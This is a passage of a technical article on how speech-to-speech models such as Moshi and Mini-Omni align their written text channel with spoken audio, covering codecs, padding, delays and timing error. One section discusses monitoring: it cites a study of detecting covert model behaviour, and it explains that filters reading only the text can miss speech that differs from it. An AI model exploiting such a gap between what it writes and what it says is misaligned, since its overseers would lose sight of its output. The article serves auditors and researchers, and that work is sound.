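# Timing alignment between text channels and audio in speech-to-speech models

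## How a speech model writes and speaks at the same time

A speech-to-speech model is a neural network that takes in spoken language and answers in spoken language. Older voice assistants chain three programs. The first transcribes the user's speech, the second, a text language model, composes a reply, and the third reads the reply aloud. Their delays add up, typically to several seconds, and the transcript omits the user's tone of voice. Speech-to-speech models work on the audio directly, but many also produce a text version of the answer, token by token, while speaking it. This text sequence is called the text channel, and developers and auditors can read it like subtitles. How much they should trust it depends on how the model generates the text and audio and keeps them aligned.

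### From sound to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In text, a token is a word or part of one. A recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, so it must first pass through a codec, a network that turns sound into discrete tokens and back. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a codec's three parts. An encoder condenses short stretches of sound into vectors (lists of numbers), a quantizer replaces each vector with tokens, which are entries from learned tables, and a decoder rebuilds a waveform from the tokens.

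One example is Moshi, which the Paris laboratory Kyutai released in 2024 and which *Voice Agents* (2026), a recent survey, still lists among the designs for models that listen and speak at once. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's codec, Mimi. Mimi's encoder shortens the waveform in five steps, by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2, or 1,920 in total. This reduces 24,000 measurements a second to 12.5 frames a second, each covering 80 milliseconds of sound. Mimi describes each frame with eight tokens, each chosen from a table of 2,048 entries. Identifying one entry takes 11 bits, so a second of speech takes 8 × 11 × 12.5 = 1,100 bits.

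The first of the eight tokens, the semantic token, mainly carries the speech sounds. Arora and colleagues reasonably prefer to call such tokens "phonetic", since they have little to do with meaning, but the older name has stuck. The other seven, the acoustic tokens, add the voice and the sound quality. Each one encodes what the acoustic tokens before it did not capture.

Generation then works much as it does in a text model. From everything so far the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a random draw picks one, and the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. In Moshi a large network reads all earlier frames and condenses them into one vector. The text token for the current step comes straight from that vector. A smaller network then predicts the semantic token and after it the acoustic tokens (which in practice belong to the frame before). In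 symbols, with V(s,k) for token k at step s, each draw comes from

P( V(s,k) | all earlier steps, V(s,1), …, V(s,k−1) ).

At each step, the model generates a text token before it generates the audio. The decoder then plays 80 milliseconds of audio, and the next step begins. Each step also takes in the user's speech as eight more tokens, which lets the model listen while it talks.

### Why the model also writes

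None of this requires text, but models trained only on speech learn vocabulary and grammar and very little else. Défossez and colleagues call their factual knowledge and reasoning "poor-to-nonexistent". Text models learn far more because there is far more text to train them on. Designers therefore start with a text model and have it generate words as text before generating their sounds. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of small models that includes the audio model LFM2-Audio, compares this to a chain of thought. Arora and colleagues point out that this approach also lets developers check what a model answers separately from how well it pronounces the answer.

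Early designs wrote the whole answer before speaking. *SpeechGPT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that transcribes the question, writes its reply and then speaks it. Spectron, which Nachmani, Levkovitch and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Spoken Question Answering and Speech Continuation Using Spectrogram-Powered LLM*, also finishes its text before producing any sound. Writing first makes the user wait longer. In simulations, Mitsui, Mitsuda and colleagues (2024), in *PSLM*, found median waits of 0.92 to 1.03 seconds for write-first models and 0.54 seconds for their own model, which generates text and speech in parallel.

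A write-first model's wait also grows with the length of its answer. At the 50 tokens a second that Mitsui and colleagues assumed, every additional 50 tokens of text delay its speech by another second, while the parallel model's wait stays constant. For live conversation, this is close to a decisive reason to write and speak at the same time. But the text and audio sequences then run side by side at different speeds, a difficulty that write-first models don't have.

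### The rate mismatch

One second of speech fills 12.5 Mimi frames but contains only about 3 to 4 text tokens. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured a mean of 3.32 text tokens a second on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of read audiobooks. Nearly three frames in four therefore have no new text token to go with them. Each frame has eight audio tokens, so the audio comes to 100 tokens a second. The figures vary by codec and language, but the gap is always wide. In the Japanese data of Mitsui and colleagues, with 50 speech tokens a second, the average answer had 34 text tokens and 387 speech tokens.

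If a model wrote one text token per frame, it would finish a 12-token sentence after 12 frames, or 0.96 seconds, but speaking that sentence at the LibriSpeech rate takes 3.6 seconds. When the last word is written, the voice is still near the start of the sentence, and the text lead (how far the text is ahead of the words being heard) has grown to more than two and a half seconds. Halving the audio rate does not fix this. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech synthesizer that alternates one text token with one 160-millisecond audio step, and still treats text that ends before the speech as the common case.

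Designers have four main remedies, and most models combine several:

- Padding fills the text channel with tokens that stand for no word while the audio catches up; Moshi has its filler between words.
- A delay shifts one channel against the other by a fixed number of frames or seconds.
- Word timestamps let designers place each word's text tokens, in the training data, at the frame where the recording has that word.
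- Interleaving puts text and audio tokens alternately in a single sequence, as in LFM2-Audio, which generates 6 text tokens, then 12 audio tokens, and repeats.

How a model arranges text and speech tokens affects its speed as well as their alignment. *TurnGuide* (2025) describes a model that interleaves chunks of five text and five speech tokens, and calculates a delay of 0.69 seconds before the first sound. Moshi's theoretical delay is 0.16 seconds, the length of two frames.

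Another approach is to reduce the mismatch between the token rates of speech and text. Ye and colleagues kept a text model frozen, held the information rate of the speech at 600 bits a second, and varied only how many tokens carried it, from 50 a second down to 2.08. The model answered spoken questions best at 4.17 tokens a second, which is close to the rate of text. In *TASTE2*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and attach exactly one audio vector to each text token. Their model keeps 98.2% of the accuracy of its text-only counterpart on a spoken question set, compared with 83.1% for Moshi and 29.7% for Mini-Omni, another parallel design, by their measurements. Those three models differ in much besides sequence length, so the frozen-model experiment is better evidence that the mismatch does harm. A drawback of TASTE2 is that the deployed system takes 2.7 seconds on average to start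 speaking.

Some recent models also produce thinking text, which is easy to confuse with the text channel. In *RUBATO* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the text of the spoken answer stays aligned with 80-millisecond audio frames, while a separate thinking stream is not tied to those frames and runs as fast as the hardware allows. The thinking stream holds reasoning that is not meant to be heard, so it need not match the audio, but a difference between the text channel and the audio might be a fault.

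### Three questions about the text

The question "Does the text reflect what is spoken at this moment?" combines three questions, and a model can pass on one and fail on another.

1. Content agreement: do the text and the audio contain the same words?
2. Timing agreement: does each word appear in both at the same moment?
3. Causation: would other text have produced other speech?

In a hypothetical example, a traveller asks a voice assistant about a train, and the text channel reads "The train leaves at nine fifteen." The voice speaks exactly those words, but the text is complete after half a second and the speech takes two seconds, so the channels agree in content but not in timing. If the traveller interrupts after "leaves at", the log contains a departure time that the traveller never heard. The opposite failure occurs if the voice keeps perfect time with the text but says "nine fifty".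 Five of the six words match, each at the right moment, but the traveller hears the wrong departure time and misses the train.

The text channel can match the speech without influencing it. For example, both channels might contain "nine fifteen", aligned frame by frame. If an experimenter changes "nine" to "ten" in the text channel during generation and the model still says "nine", the original text matched the speech but did not influence that word.

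In the typical full-duplex model (one that listens and speaks at the same time) that *The Silent Thought* (2026) describes, the speech decoder receives both the text tokens and the language model's hidden states, the internal vectors that produced the text. Information about the next word can reach the speech decoder through either one. Mitsui and colleagues' model draws the text and speech tokens of each step independently, so its text tokens can affect only later audio.

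A match between the text and the audio is therefore poor evidence that one caused the other. Défossez and colleagues made the same design work as either a speech synthesizer or a speech recognizer by changing the delay between the channels. When the text is supplied from outside and runs ahead of the audio, the model synthesizes speech, and the text determines the audio. The model becomes a recognizer when the audio is supplied and runs ahead, so its text records what has already sounded. The text and audio could match very well in both cases.

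The distinction matters most to people who use the text to supervise a model. In text-only systems, extra text can make a model easier to monitor. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write eight internal streams of text beside its visible answer. A second language model classified covert behaviour from that model's reasoning nearly twice as accurately as from the original model's. But the user of a voice model hears audio, and a filter that reads only the text will pass "nine fifteen" even if the voice says something else. A filter that removes a word from the text works only if the text determines what the voice says; if the voice draws on the hidden states instead, the word is still spoken.

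*FLM-Audio* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that may still be speaking word A when its text channel has reached word B or C. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's hidden states represent, may label the hidden state at a given frame with the word in the text channel. When the text is ahead, that label would attach the wrong word to the sound. Researchers can correct for a constant lead by shifting one channel back by the known amount, but if the lead changes within a sentence, they need to measure it separately for every word.

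### Checking the words and the times

To test content agreement, researchers usually run the model's audio through automatic speech recognition (ASR), a program that turns a recording into text, and compare the result with the text channel. The standard score is the word error rate:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the reference text.

If a transcript has "nine fifty" where the six-word reference has "nine fifteen", one word in six is wrong and the word error rate (WER) is 17%. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters.

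The recognizer's own mistakes affect both scores. Mitsui and colleagues found a CER of 5.25% between their model's written answers and its transcribed speech when the model was given the correct text of the question. As a control, they had an ordinary synthesizer read reference answers aloud from the text, and these scored 7.35%. An error rate of a few percent may therefore include no disagreement between the model's text and speech. The recognizer can also hide a mismatch that a listener would notice, by restoring a slurred word from its context.

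WER also doesn't measure timing. A text channel that finishes three seconds early gets the same score as one in sync with the audio. To measure timing, researchers use forced alignment, which takes a recording and its transcript and finds when each word occurs. The aligner in *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a project that prepares Bible recordings for speech synthesis, converts the text into phonemes (the basic sounds of a language). It then searches for the best way to match the phonemes, in order, to the audio, and outputs a start and end time for every word. Subtracting the time when a word appeared in the text channel from its time in the audio gives that word's text lead.

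Forced alignment assumes that the transcript is correct, so the words need checking before anyone relies on the times. Some of the Bible recordings open with a narrator's announcement that is missing from the scripture text, and the project had to add a dummy line to the transcript to account for that audio. Similarly, an aligner given "fifteen" will try to assign it a time even where the voice said "fifty".

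Timestamps of this kind also go into the training data of models that align text and audio word by word. Défossez and colleagues got theirs from Whisper, a speech recognizer that outputs the start time of each word. Yao and colleagues aligned whole sentences instead, arguing that word-level timestamps take a lot of resources to produce and that their errors carry over into what the model learns.

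## Word-by-word alignment in Moshi

Moshi's text channel, which Kyutai calls the inner monologue, transcribes the model's own speech, and each word should appear there when the voice starts to say it. Kyutai published the architecture and the training recipe. The architecture guarantees that the model produces exactly one text token at every step and picks it before any of that step's audio. Whether the token matches the word being spoken depends on what the network learned from its training examples.

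### One step of generation

Moshi's large and small networks are both transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The large one, the Temporal Transformer, has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. It started out as Helium, a text model that Kyutai trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of English. The small one, the Depth Transformer, has 6 layers.

In the design of Défossez and colleagues, the text and audio tokens of each earlier step enter the Temporal Transformer together, as a sum of learned vectors, and it outputs a context vector, z(s). A single layer (Linear) scores each of 32,000 text tokens from z(s), and the Depth Transformer scores the audio tokens. With softmax as the function that turns scores into probabilities:

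z(s) = Temporal( V(0), …, V(s−1) )

V(s,1) is a draw from softmax( Linear( z(s) ) )

V(s,k) is a draw from softmax( Depth( z(s), V(s,1), …, V(s,k−1) ) ) for k > 1

The Depth Transformer receives z(s) directly as well as the text token. If z(s) already encodes "Paris" as the next word, the voice could start saying "Paris" even when sampling has put a different word in the text.

Moshi's handling of numbers shows that the audio must depend partly on the direct route. Helium's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the text for 1984 starts with the token "1". The speech starts with the n of "nineteen", which depends on the 9, and the model samples the 9 one step later. If text and sound start in the same frame, the first audio tokens have to match a digit that is not yet in the text channel. Either z(s) already encodes that digit, or the model starts saying "nineteen" and then chooses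 the 9 to match the audio.

### Seventeen streams and the acoustic delay

Each step of the full model has 17 tokens, one for each of these parallel streams:

| Stream | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moshi's text |
| 2 | Moshi's semantic token |
| 3–9 | Moshi's seven acoustic tokens, from an earlier frame |
| 10 | The user's semantic token |
| 11–17 | The user's seven acoustic tokens, from an earlier frame |

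In a live conversation, Moshi generates streams 1 to 9, and the user's microphone supplies the rest. The user has no text stream, so a log of the text channel contains only Moshi's half of the conversation. Défossez and colleagues left out a user text stream because they thought transcribing the user in real time would be hard, and they did not want to depend on a separate speech recognizer.

The acoustic tokens lag behind the semantic token by a fixed number of frames, the acoustic delay τ. If A(s,q) is the q-th audio token that Mimi assigns to frame s, the streams contain

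V(s,2) = A(s,1) and V(s,q+1) = A(s−τ,q) for q = 2, …, 8.

Kyutai used a delay of τ = 2 in pre-training, the long first phase of training, and τ = 1 afterwards. The delay lets the large Temporal Transformer process a frame's semantic token before the model generates that frame's acoustic tokens, so the small Depth Transformer does not have to model the dependence between them alone. Défossez and colleagues found that the delay made the speech more stable.

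The delay also affects comparisons between the text and what a listener hears. Mimi needs all eight tokens to rebuild a frame, and with τ = 1 the last seven arrive one step late. So even if every word is in the right frame, its text appears 80 milliseconds before its sound can start to play. This part of the text lead is constant, so a single shift corrects for it.

### Where each word goes

The alignment comes from the training data. Défossez and colleagues converted Whisper's start time for each word into a frame number. They filled the whole text channel with PAD tokens, then wrote each word's tokens into consecutive frames from the word's start. They put an EPAD token, which marks the end of the padding, in the frame before each word. With EPAD, the model first predicts whether a new word is about to start, then which word it is. They found this useful, though "not strictly necessary".

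Later work on related models suggests that such markers matter little. *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (2026) describes a model that transcribes the user's speech while producing its own. Adding an end-of-word token made no significant difference. *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026) points out that some speech recognizers output word times without a word-start token.

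The formula in the Moshi paper and the explanation next to it seem to differ by one frame. For a word that starts in frame t, the formula puts EPAD in frame t−1 and the word's j-th token in frame t+j. If j counts from 1, the first token goes in frame t+1, which leaves a PAD in frame t between EPAD and the word. According to the explanation, the first token goes in frame t, where the word starts.

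Kyutai's other statements favour the version without a gap. In an example from the Hugging Face documentation for Défossez and colleagues' model, the next word directly follows EPAD. On the same site, RonanMcGovern, in *What is the tokenization and alignment approach?*, asked Kyutai how to prepare training data for its speech-to-text model, which has the same kind of padded text channel. A Kyutai developer confirmed that the marker goes just before every new word and that all the word's tokens come right after it. The developer's answers are less consistent about whether the timestamp belongs to the marker or to the word's first token, which leaves an uncertainty of 80 milliseconds.

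The example below puts the first token in frame t and EPAD in frame t−1. Moshi says "It is Paris", and the times are invented. "It" starts at 0.42 seconds, "is" at 0.58 and "Paris" at 0.83, and the sentence ends at 1.32. Frames are numbered from zero, so frame n starts at n × 0.08 seconds, and each start time is rounded down to its frame. "Paris" is split into two tokens, "Pa" and "ris", to show how longer words are handled.

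| Frame | Time (s) | Text channel | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.00–0.32 | PAD | silence |
| 4 | 0.32–0.40 | EPAD | silence |
| 5 | 0.40–0.48 | It | "It" starts at 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.48–0.56 | EPAD | "It" |
| 7 | 0.56–0.64 | is | "is" starts at 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.64–0.72 | PAD | "is" |
| 9 | 0.72–0.80 | EPAD | "is" |
| 10 | 0.80–0.88 | Pa | "Paris" starts at 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.88–0.96 | ris | "Paris" |
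| 12–16 | 0.96–1.36 | PAD | "Paris" until 1.32 |

PAD also appears during speech, so it does not mean silence. In frame 8 the text channel contains PAD while the voice is in the middle of "is", and it contains only padding for most of "Paris". The one-frame question also affects the EPAD for "is". Under the literal formula, "It" would move to frame 6, where that EPAD belongs. Kyutai's rule is that an EPAD must not overwrite a word, so "is" would lose its marker.

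This alignment process applies only to the training data. When Moshi talks to a user, it has no Whisper timestamps. It samples every PAD, EPAD and word from its learned probabilities, and the published procedure has no step that holds a word back until its sound is due.

*KMoshi (init)*, an unfinished Korean model, has both text and audio streams, but they don't yet agree. It joins Qwen3-8B, a text model that can handle Korean, to audio components trained with a different text model. The combined model already writes fluent text, but spidyun, who built it, expects its audio to be noise until the parts have trained together, because the audio components are not yet aligned with the new text model.

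### What the training rewards

During pre-training, Défossez and colleagues shifted the text relative to the audio by a random amount between −0.6 and +0.6 seconds, or up to seven and a half frames in either direction. The text came first in some examples, as in a speech synthesizer, and the audio came first in others, as in a speech recognizer. They fixed the delay at zero only after pre-training. Pre-training took a million steps and the later stages took 140,000, so about one training step in eight used the timing that Moshi has in conversation.

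Moshi's pre-training masked text tokens with a probability of 30%, so the model had to predict some of the audio without the matching text. This probably makes the voice more robust to gaps and errors in the text, but may make it harder to control by editing the text.

In English conversation, padding (PAD) makes up about 65% of the text channel, so a network could score well on text by predicting PAD nearly all the time. Défossez and colleagues therefore halved PAD's weight in the training loss, the number that training minimizes. This cuts PAD's share of the total text weight from 65% to 48% (0.325 out of 0.675). Kyutai's *Moshi-Finetune*, a toolkit for training Moshi further on new recordings, has a setting for this weight, and its documentation gives the same reason.

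The loss has one part for text and one for audio. Both use cross-entropy (CE), which is large when the model gave the correct token a low probability:

L = average over steps of [ CE(text) + Σ α(k) · CE(audio stream k) / Σ α(k) ]

The weight α is 100 for semantic tokens and 1 for acoustic tokens. With two speakers there are two semantic and fourteen acoustic streams, so the weights add up to 214, and Moshi's own semantic token accounts for 47% of the total audio weight. The text token counts as much as all sixteen audio tokens together.

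Each term in this loss checks one stream against the recording or its transcript, and no term compares the text with the audio. Training still encourages the two to agree indirectly. When the network predicts a semantic token in training, it has the correct text token as input (unless that token is masked), and it predicts the sound better if it uses that token. A network that learned the statistics of its data perfectly would produce text and audio that match as closely as Whisper's transcripts match the recordings.

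Real networks fall short of that, and the loss doesn't penalize more heavily the errors that matter most to someone reading the text. If the text has "fifteen", giving a high probability to the sounds of "fifty" raises the loss no more than any other equally bad guess about a few frames of audio. The model is also given the correct history at every step in training, but in conversation the history is its own output, so after a first mismatch it has to continue from a situation that was rare in its training data.

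### Where text and sound can come apart

Some of the imprecision is already in the training data. Rounding a word's start time down to a frame puts its text up to 80 milliseconds before its sound. These errors do not add up over a sentence, because each word is placed by its own timestamp. Défossez and colleagues give 80 milliseconds as the precision of the word times from a speech recognizer built from Moshi. That is the length of one frame, the best precision the system could have, so the actual error may be larger.

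Timestamp errors can be larger than the rounding. A word that Whisper places 200 milliseconds too late ends up two or three frames from its sound. The network learns a blurred alignment if such errors fall in both directions, or a shifted one if they are all early or all late. Long silences are known to make timestamps less reliable, so Kyutai switched to a separate package, whisper-timestamped, for its recordings of phone calls, where one channel is silent while the other person talks. Users of *Moshi-Finetune* have to supply their own timestamped transcripts, so their alignment can be no more accurate than those timestamps.

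Whether a timestamp marks the start or the end of a word also matters. Moshi's text has to come early enough to guide the sound, so the start is the natural choice. A recognizer usually needs the audio of a word before it can transcribe it, and many recipes use the end. *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026) gives an explicit rule for a recognizer with 80-millisecond frames. A word that ends at time e goes into frame ⌈e / 0.08⌉ + τ, where the brackets mean rounding up and τ is here the text delay in frames.

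Mixing up the two conventions causes errors of several frames. RonanMcGovern expected the text of Kyutai's speech-to-text model to lag by 0.5 seconds but found a lag of 0.8 to 0.9. The developer then confirmed that the model's half-second delay starts at the end of each word. The lag from the start of a word is half a second plus the word's length, which varies, so no single shift can remove it.

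Moshi has a similar effect within words, but in the opposite direction. It writes a word's tokens in consecutive frames, however long the word takes to say, so the text can finish before the voice does. In the example, the text of "Paris" is complete at 0.96 seconds and the voice finishes the word at 1.32 seconds. In correctly aligned data, this lead cannot exceed the length of a word, a much tighter limit than in a model that writes whole sentences ahead.

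The opposite problem arises when a word has more tokens than its sound has frames. Défossez and colleagues write that words usually do not overlap in the text channel, because text is much more compact than audio. Numbers and rare names with many tokens are likely exceptions. Suppose a speaker says "one million people" and Whisper writes "1,000,000 people". If each digit and comma is a separate token, the number takes nine tokens, while "one million" may last half a second, or about six frames. The token for "people" is then due in the seventh frame. Under the literal formula, it would replace one zero, and the text channel would contain "1,000,", then "people", then "00".

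The Kyutai developer who answered RonanMcGovern recommended either discarding such sequences or pushing the marker and the next word back until the long word is complete, then returning to normal timing as soon as there is room. In the example, shifting them moves the marker to the tenth frame and "people" to the eleventh, 320 milliseconds after the sound of "people" begins. Discarding sequences gives the model less practice with the long numbers and names that cause the problem, while shifting trains it on text that runs late. The advice concerns the speech-to-text model, and Kyutai may have treated Moshi's own data differently.

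Fast speech also removes some EPADs. If the previous word's last token occupies the frame just before a new word, the marker has no free frame and the new word follows directly. A program that finds word starts by looking for EPAD will miss these cases. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes another streaming recognizer, which deliberately omits its boundary marker when consecutive words are due in the same frame. Its developers found this grouping crucial for preserving the language model's text abilities.

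In conversation, the model must also generate the right amount of padding by itself. If it samples one PAD too few, the next word appears a frame early. These errors need not accumulate, because the Temporal Transformer reads the audio tokens of earlier steps as well as the text, and the audio tokens contain information about how much of the current word has been spoken. The network could use this information to correct its timing, but how well it does so has to be measured.

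### Hindi and Japanese versions

Two teams have rebuilt Moshi for other languages, and both had to train a new text channel for it. Singh, Dhir and colleagues (2026) adapted it to Hindi in *Human-1*. Moshi's tokenizer does not cover the Devanagari script, so they trained a new one with the same number of tokens and reset every part of the network that depends on the text vocabulary. They kept the rest, including the parts that handle audio. Their data came from 26,000 hours of Hindi conversation with each speaker on a separate channel, and they used WhisperX to find when each word was spoken. Like Kyutai, they halved the weight of PAD.

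Training the new text channel took about 10,000 steps, or 13 hours on eight processors, after which the model predicted about 70% of the non-PAD text tokens correctly. This shows that the network can relearn a word-by-word text channel fairly quickly when the audio parts stay in place. But the 70% figure measures how often the model's predictions match the transcript when it is given the correct history. It does not measure whether the model's own speech matches its own text.

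Singh and colleagues then trained on a smaller, selected set of recordings. On recordings held out from training, the text loss began to rise steadily after about 4,800 steps, while the audio loss was still slowly falling. They chose the version with the lowest combined text and audio loss, a measure that can hide a worsening text channel when the audio improves.

In *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System*, Ohashi, Iizuka and colleagues (2025) built J-Moshi from about 69,000 hours of Japanese podcasts and online videos. They used WhisperX to get a time for every text token, whereas Kyutai's rule needs a time only for each word. A long word's tokens can then spread across its audio, which should reduce how far the text runs ahead of the audio within a word.

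PAD fills about 88% of J-Moshi's text channel and about 75% of the Hindi one, against 65% in English. Ohashi and colleagues attribute this to Japanese writing, in which a single character can stand for several sounds, and Singh and colleagues suspect that their Hindi vocabulary needs fewer tokens per second. Part of the difference may instead arise because both adaptations put only one speaker in the text channel, which is all PAD while the other person talks. If J-Moshi's chosen speakers talked half of the time, the 12% of frames with text would be 24% of the frames in which they speak, or 3 tokens a second, which is close to the rate of English text. Kyutai's 65% probably doesn't come from a channel that is silent half of the time, since the remaining 35% would then mean almost 9 tokens for every second of speech.

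Halving the PAD weight reduces PAD's share of the text weight less in Japanese than in Hindi or English. PAD still has 79% of the text weight in Japanese, compared with 60% in Hindi and 48% in English. Ohashi and colleagues suggest adjusting the PAD weight for Japanese, but they trained J-Moshi with Kyutai's setting. To match the English share, they would have to cut the weight to about an eighth instead of a half.

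The Japanese team also tried synthetic training data, in which the text and audio can differ in wording as well as timing. They turned written dialogues into 602 hours of speech, generating ten versions of each dialogue and keeping the one whose transcript was closest to the script. Even so, the selected speech had a word error rate of 24.6%. Some of those errors came from the speech recognizer, but if the scripts went into the text channel unchanged, the rest taught the model to write one word and say another.

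## Text that runs ahead of the audio in Mini-Omni and later models

Mini-Omni and several later models do not use the word-level timestamps that Moshi's training data requires. They generate one text token per step without pausing, while the audio advances at the pace of speech. The text therefore gets further ahead of the audio with every word, and no token in the text channel marks the word the listener is hearing.

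### Eight tokens per step

In *Mini-Omni*, Xie and Wu (2024) gave a language model with half a billion parameters eight output heads, which are layers that score the possible next tokens. One head is for text and seven are for audio. Each head produces a token at every step, and the sum of the eight tokens' vectors becomes the input for the next step.

The audio tokens come from a codec called SNAC, which produces tokens at three rates, whereas Mimi produces all eight of its tokens at the same rate. *SNAC* (Siuzdak, Grötschla and Lanzendörfer, 2024) describes a version for speech whose encoder shortens the waveform by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 8, or 512 in total, which turns 24,000 samples a second into 46.9 vectors a second. The finest level has one token for each vector, the middle level one for every two, and the coarsest level one for every four. A frame spans four vectors, so it has 1 +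 2 + 4 = 7 tokens and lasts 85.3 milliseconds, which makes 11.7 frames a second. The resulting 82 tokens a second, at 12 bits each, match the paper's reported bitrate of 984 bits a second.

Mini-Omni gives each of the seven tokens its own stream, or layer. The code that reassembles them, Hugging Face's *snac utils*, assigns layer 1 to the coarsest level, layers 2 and 5 to the middle level, and layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 to the finest. Layers 2 to 4 describe the first half of a frame and layers 5 to 7 the second half.

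Because the heads choose their tokens at the same moment, no token can depend on the other seven from its step. Moshi has its Depth Transformer for this. Xie and Wu use delays instead. Each layer starts one step after the previous one, so when the model picks the layer-4 token of a frame, layers 1 to 3 of that frame are already in its input. The audio as a whole starts N steps after the text, and padding fills the audio streams until then. At step s, layer q holds a token for frame

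f = s − q − N + 1.

The published code corresponds to N = 1. The table shows the first ten steps for the sentence "The train to Paris leaves at nine fifteen from platform four", assuming each word is one token. The numbers are audio frames, and a dash means padding.

| Step | Text | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | L7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | train | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
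| 3 | to | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | Paris | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | leaves | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 6 | at | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 7 | nine | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 8 | fifteen | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | from | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | platform | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Frame 1 is complete only after step 8. By then the text has reached "fifteen", but the audio covers at most the first 85 milliseconds of "The". A copy of Mini-Omni's inference program on Hugging Face waits for four complete frames before playing anything, which takes until step 11. The text channel produces "four", the last word of the sentence, in that same step, so the text is complete before the listener hears any sound.

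A larger N puts the text further ahead of the audio and delays the speech by the same number of steps. If N is at least the length of the answer, Mini-Omni writes the whole answer before speaking, as SpeechGPT does.

### How far ahead the text gets

Mini-Omni writes one text token per step at 11.7 steps a second, so a 35-token answer takes 3 seconds to write. Speech contains only 3 to 4 text tokens a second. At 3.5 tokens a second, speaking the same answer takes 10 seconds. The model in *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) writes text at the pace of speech.

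The next table follows this answer through generation. It assumes that the model runs exactly as fast as the audio plays, and it counts speech as soon as its frame is complete.

| Step | Time (s) | Tokens written | Tokens spoken | Text lead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7 | 8 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 20 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| 35 | 3.0 | 35 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| 70 | 6.0 | 35 | 18.8 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 35 | 27.8 | 7.2 |
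| 124 | 10.6 | 35 | 34.9 | 0.1 |

While the model is writing, each step adds one token to the text and about 0.3 tokens to the speech, so the lead grows by 0.7 tokens per step. For the n-th text token, the time between writing it and finishing its sound is about

0.2n + 0.6 seconds.

The constant 0.6 seconds comes from the staggered layers, and the 0.2n term comes from the rate mismatch. For the last of the 35 tokens, the 0.2n term reaches 7 seconds, so the total lead is 7.6 seconds.

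The text token at step s therefore contains almost no direct information about the sound at step s. At step 20, the text channel has the answer's twentieth token while the voice is on the fourth. If the voice follows the text, the twentieth word will sound about four and a half seconds later. After step 35, the channel contains only padding, although the listener has heard less than a quarter of the answer. Padding fills 89 of the 124 steps, or 72%. Moshi's text channel has a similar share of padding in English, but the padding is spread between the words and so indicates their timing.

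"The sound at step s" is also ambiguous here, because the audio tokens of one step belong to seven different frames. A researcher comparing the hidden state at step 20 with the audio has to choose among frames 13 to 19, which span 0.6 seconds.

Someone with only the text log could estimate which word is being spoken from the elapsed time, but the estimate gets worse as the answer goes on. After 8 seconds, a voice speaking 3 tokens a second has reached token 24, while one speaking 4 a second has reached token 32, and pauses add to the uncertainty. The text's lead over the audio also depends on the hardware, because Mini-Omni does not have to keep pace with a live microphone. A processor that generates at twice the playback speed produces the 35 tokens in 1.5 seconds, and the finished audio waits in a buffer.

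Text that appears seven seconds before its sound cannot be a transcript of that sound. The text may still not determine the speech, because the audio heads also take the hidden states as input. In the option Xie and Wu call batch-parallel decoding, the text comes from a second, text-only run of the model. Mini-Omni3, the 2026 successor, produces no speech, according to its model card on FriendliAI.

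### One start time per turn in SALM-Duplex

Unlike Mini-Omni, which takes turns with its user, NVIDIA's *SALM-Duplex* (Hu, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, 2025) listens while it speaks, but its text layout is similar. It builds on a text model with 1.1 billion parameters. A speech encoder turns the user's voice into one vector every 80 milliseconds. For the same 80 milliseconds, the model's side has one text token and four audio tokens. The model adds the vectors for both sides, so each step combines what the user and the model are doing at that time.

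Hu and colleagues call these channels time-aligned, meaning that the user's side is aligned with the model's side. The model's own text and speech are aligned only at the start of a turn. Each has its own start and end tokens, and text padding fills the rest of the turn. The training data needs no word-level timestamps. Hu and colleagues also tried word-level alignment like Moshi's and saw no improvement.

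The model tended to learn the text first, so the speech is delayed by one token to let it draw on the text. The codec's four tokens are independent of one another, so the model can predict them together without Mini-Omni's staggering. This cuts the constant part of the lead from 0.6 seconds to roughly 0.1, but the growing part is about the same. At 12.5 steps a second, the 35-token answer takes 2.8 seconds to write, and the last word is still heard about seven seconds after its text appears.

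Hu and colleagues limited turns to 25 seconds in one of their datasets. At 3.5 text tokens a second, a turn that long has about 88 tokens. The model would write them in 7 seconds, then speak for another 18 without adding text. Each step also takes in 80 milliseconds of the user's voice, so faster hardware cannot lengthen the text's lead as it can in Mini-Omni.

### A sentence at a time in RoboEgo and FLM-Audio

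Writing the text one sentence at a time limits how far it runs ahead of the audio. Two models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence use this layout, and the developers of the later one call it a contiguous monologue. The earlier model, RoboEgo, is meant for robots that watch, listen, speak and move at the same time. In RoboEgo, the first semantic token of an utterance is at step t, where its speech begins (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *RoboEgo System Card*). The text starts a fixed number of steps before t and continues without gaps. Wait tokens then fill the text channel until the speech ends.

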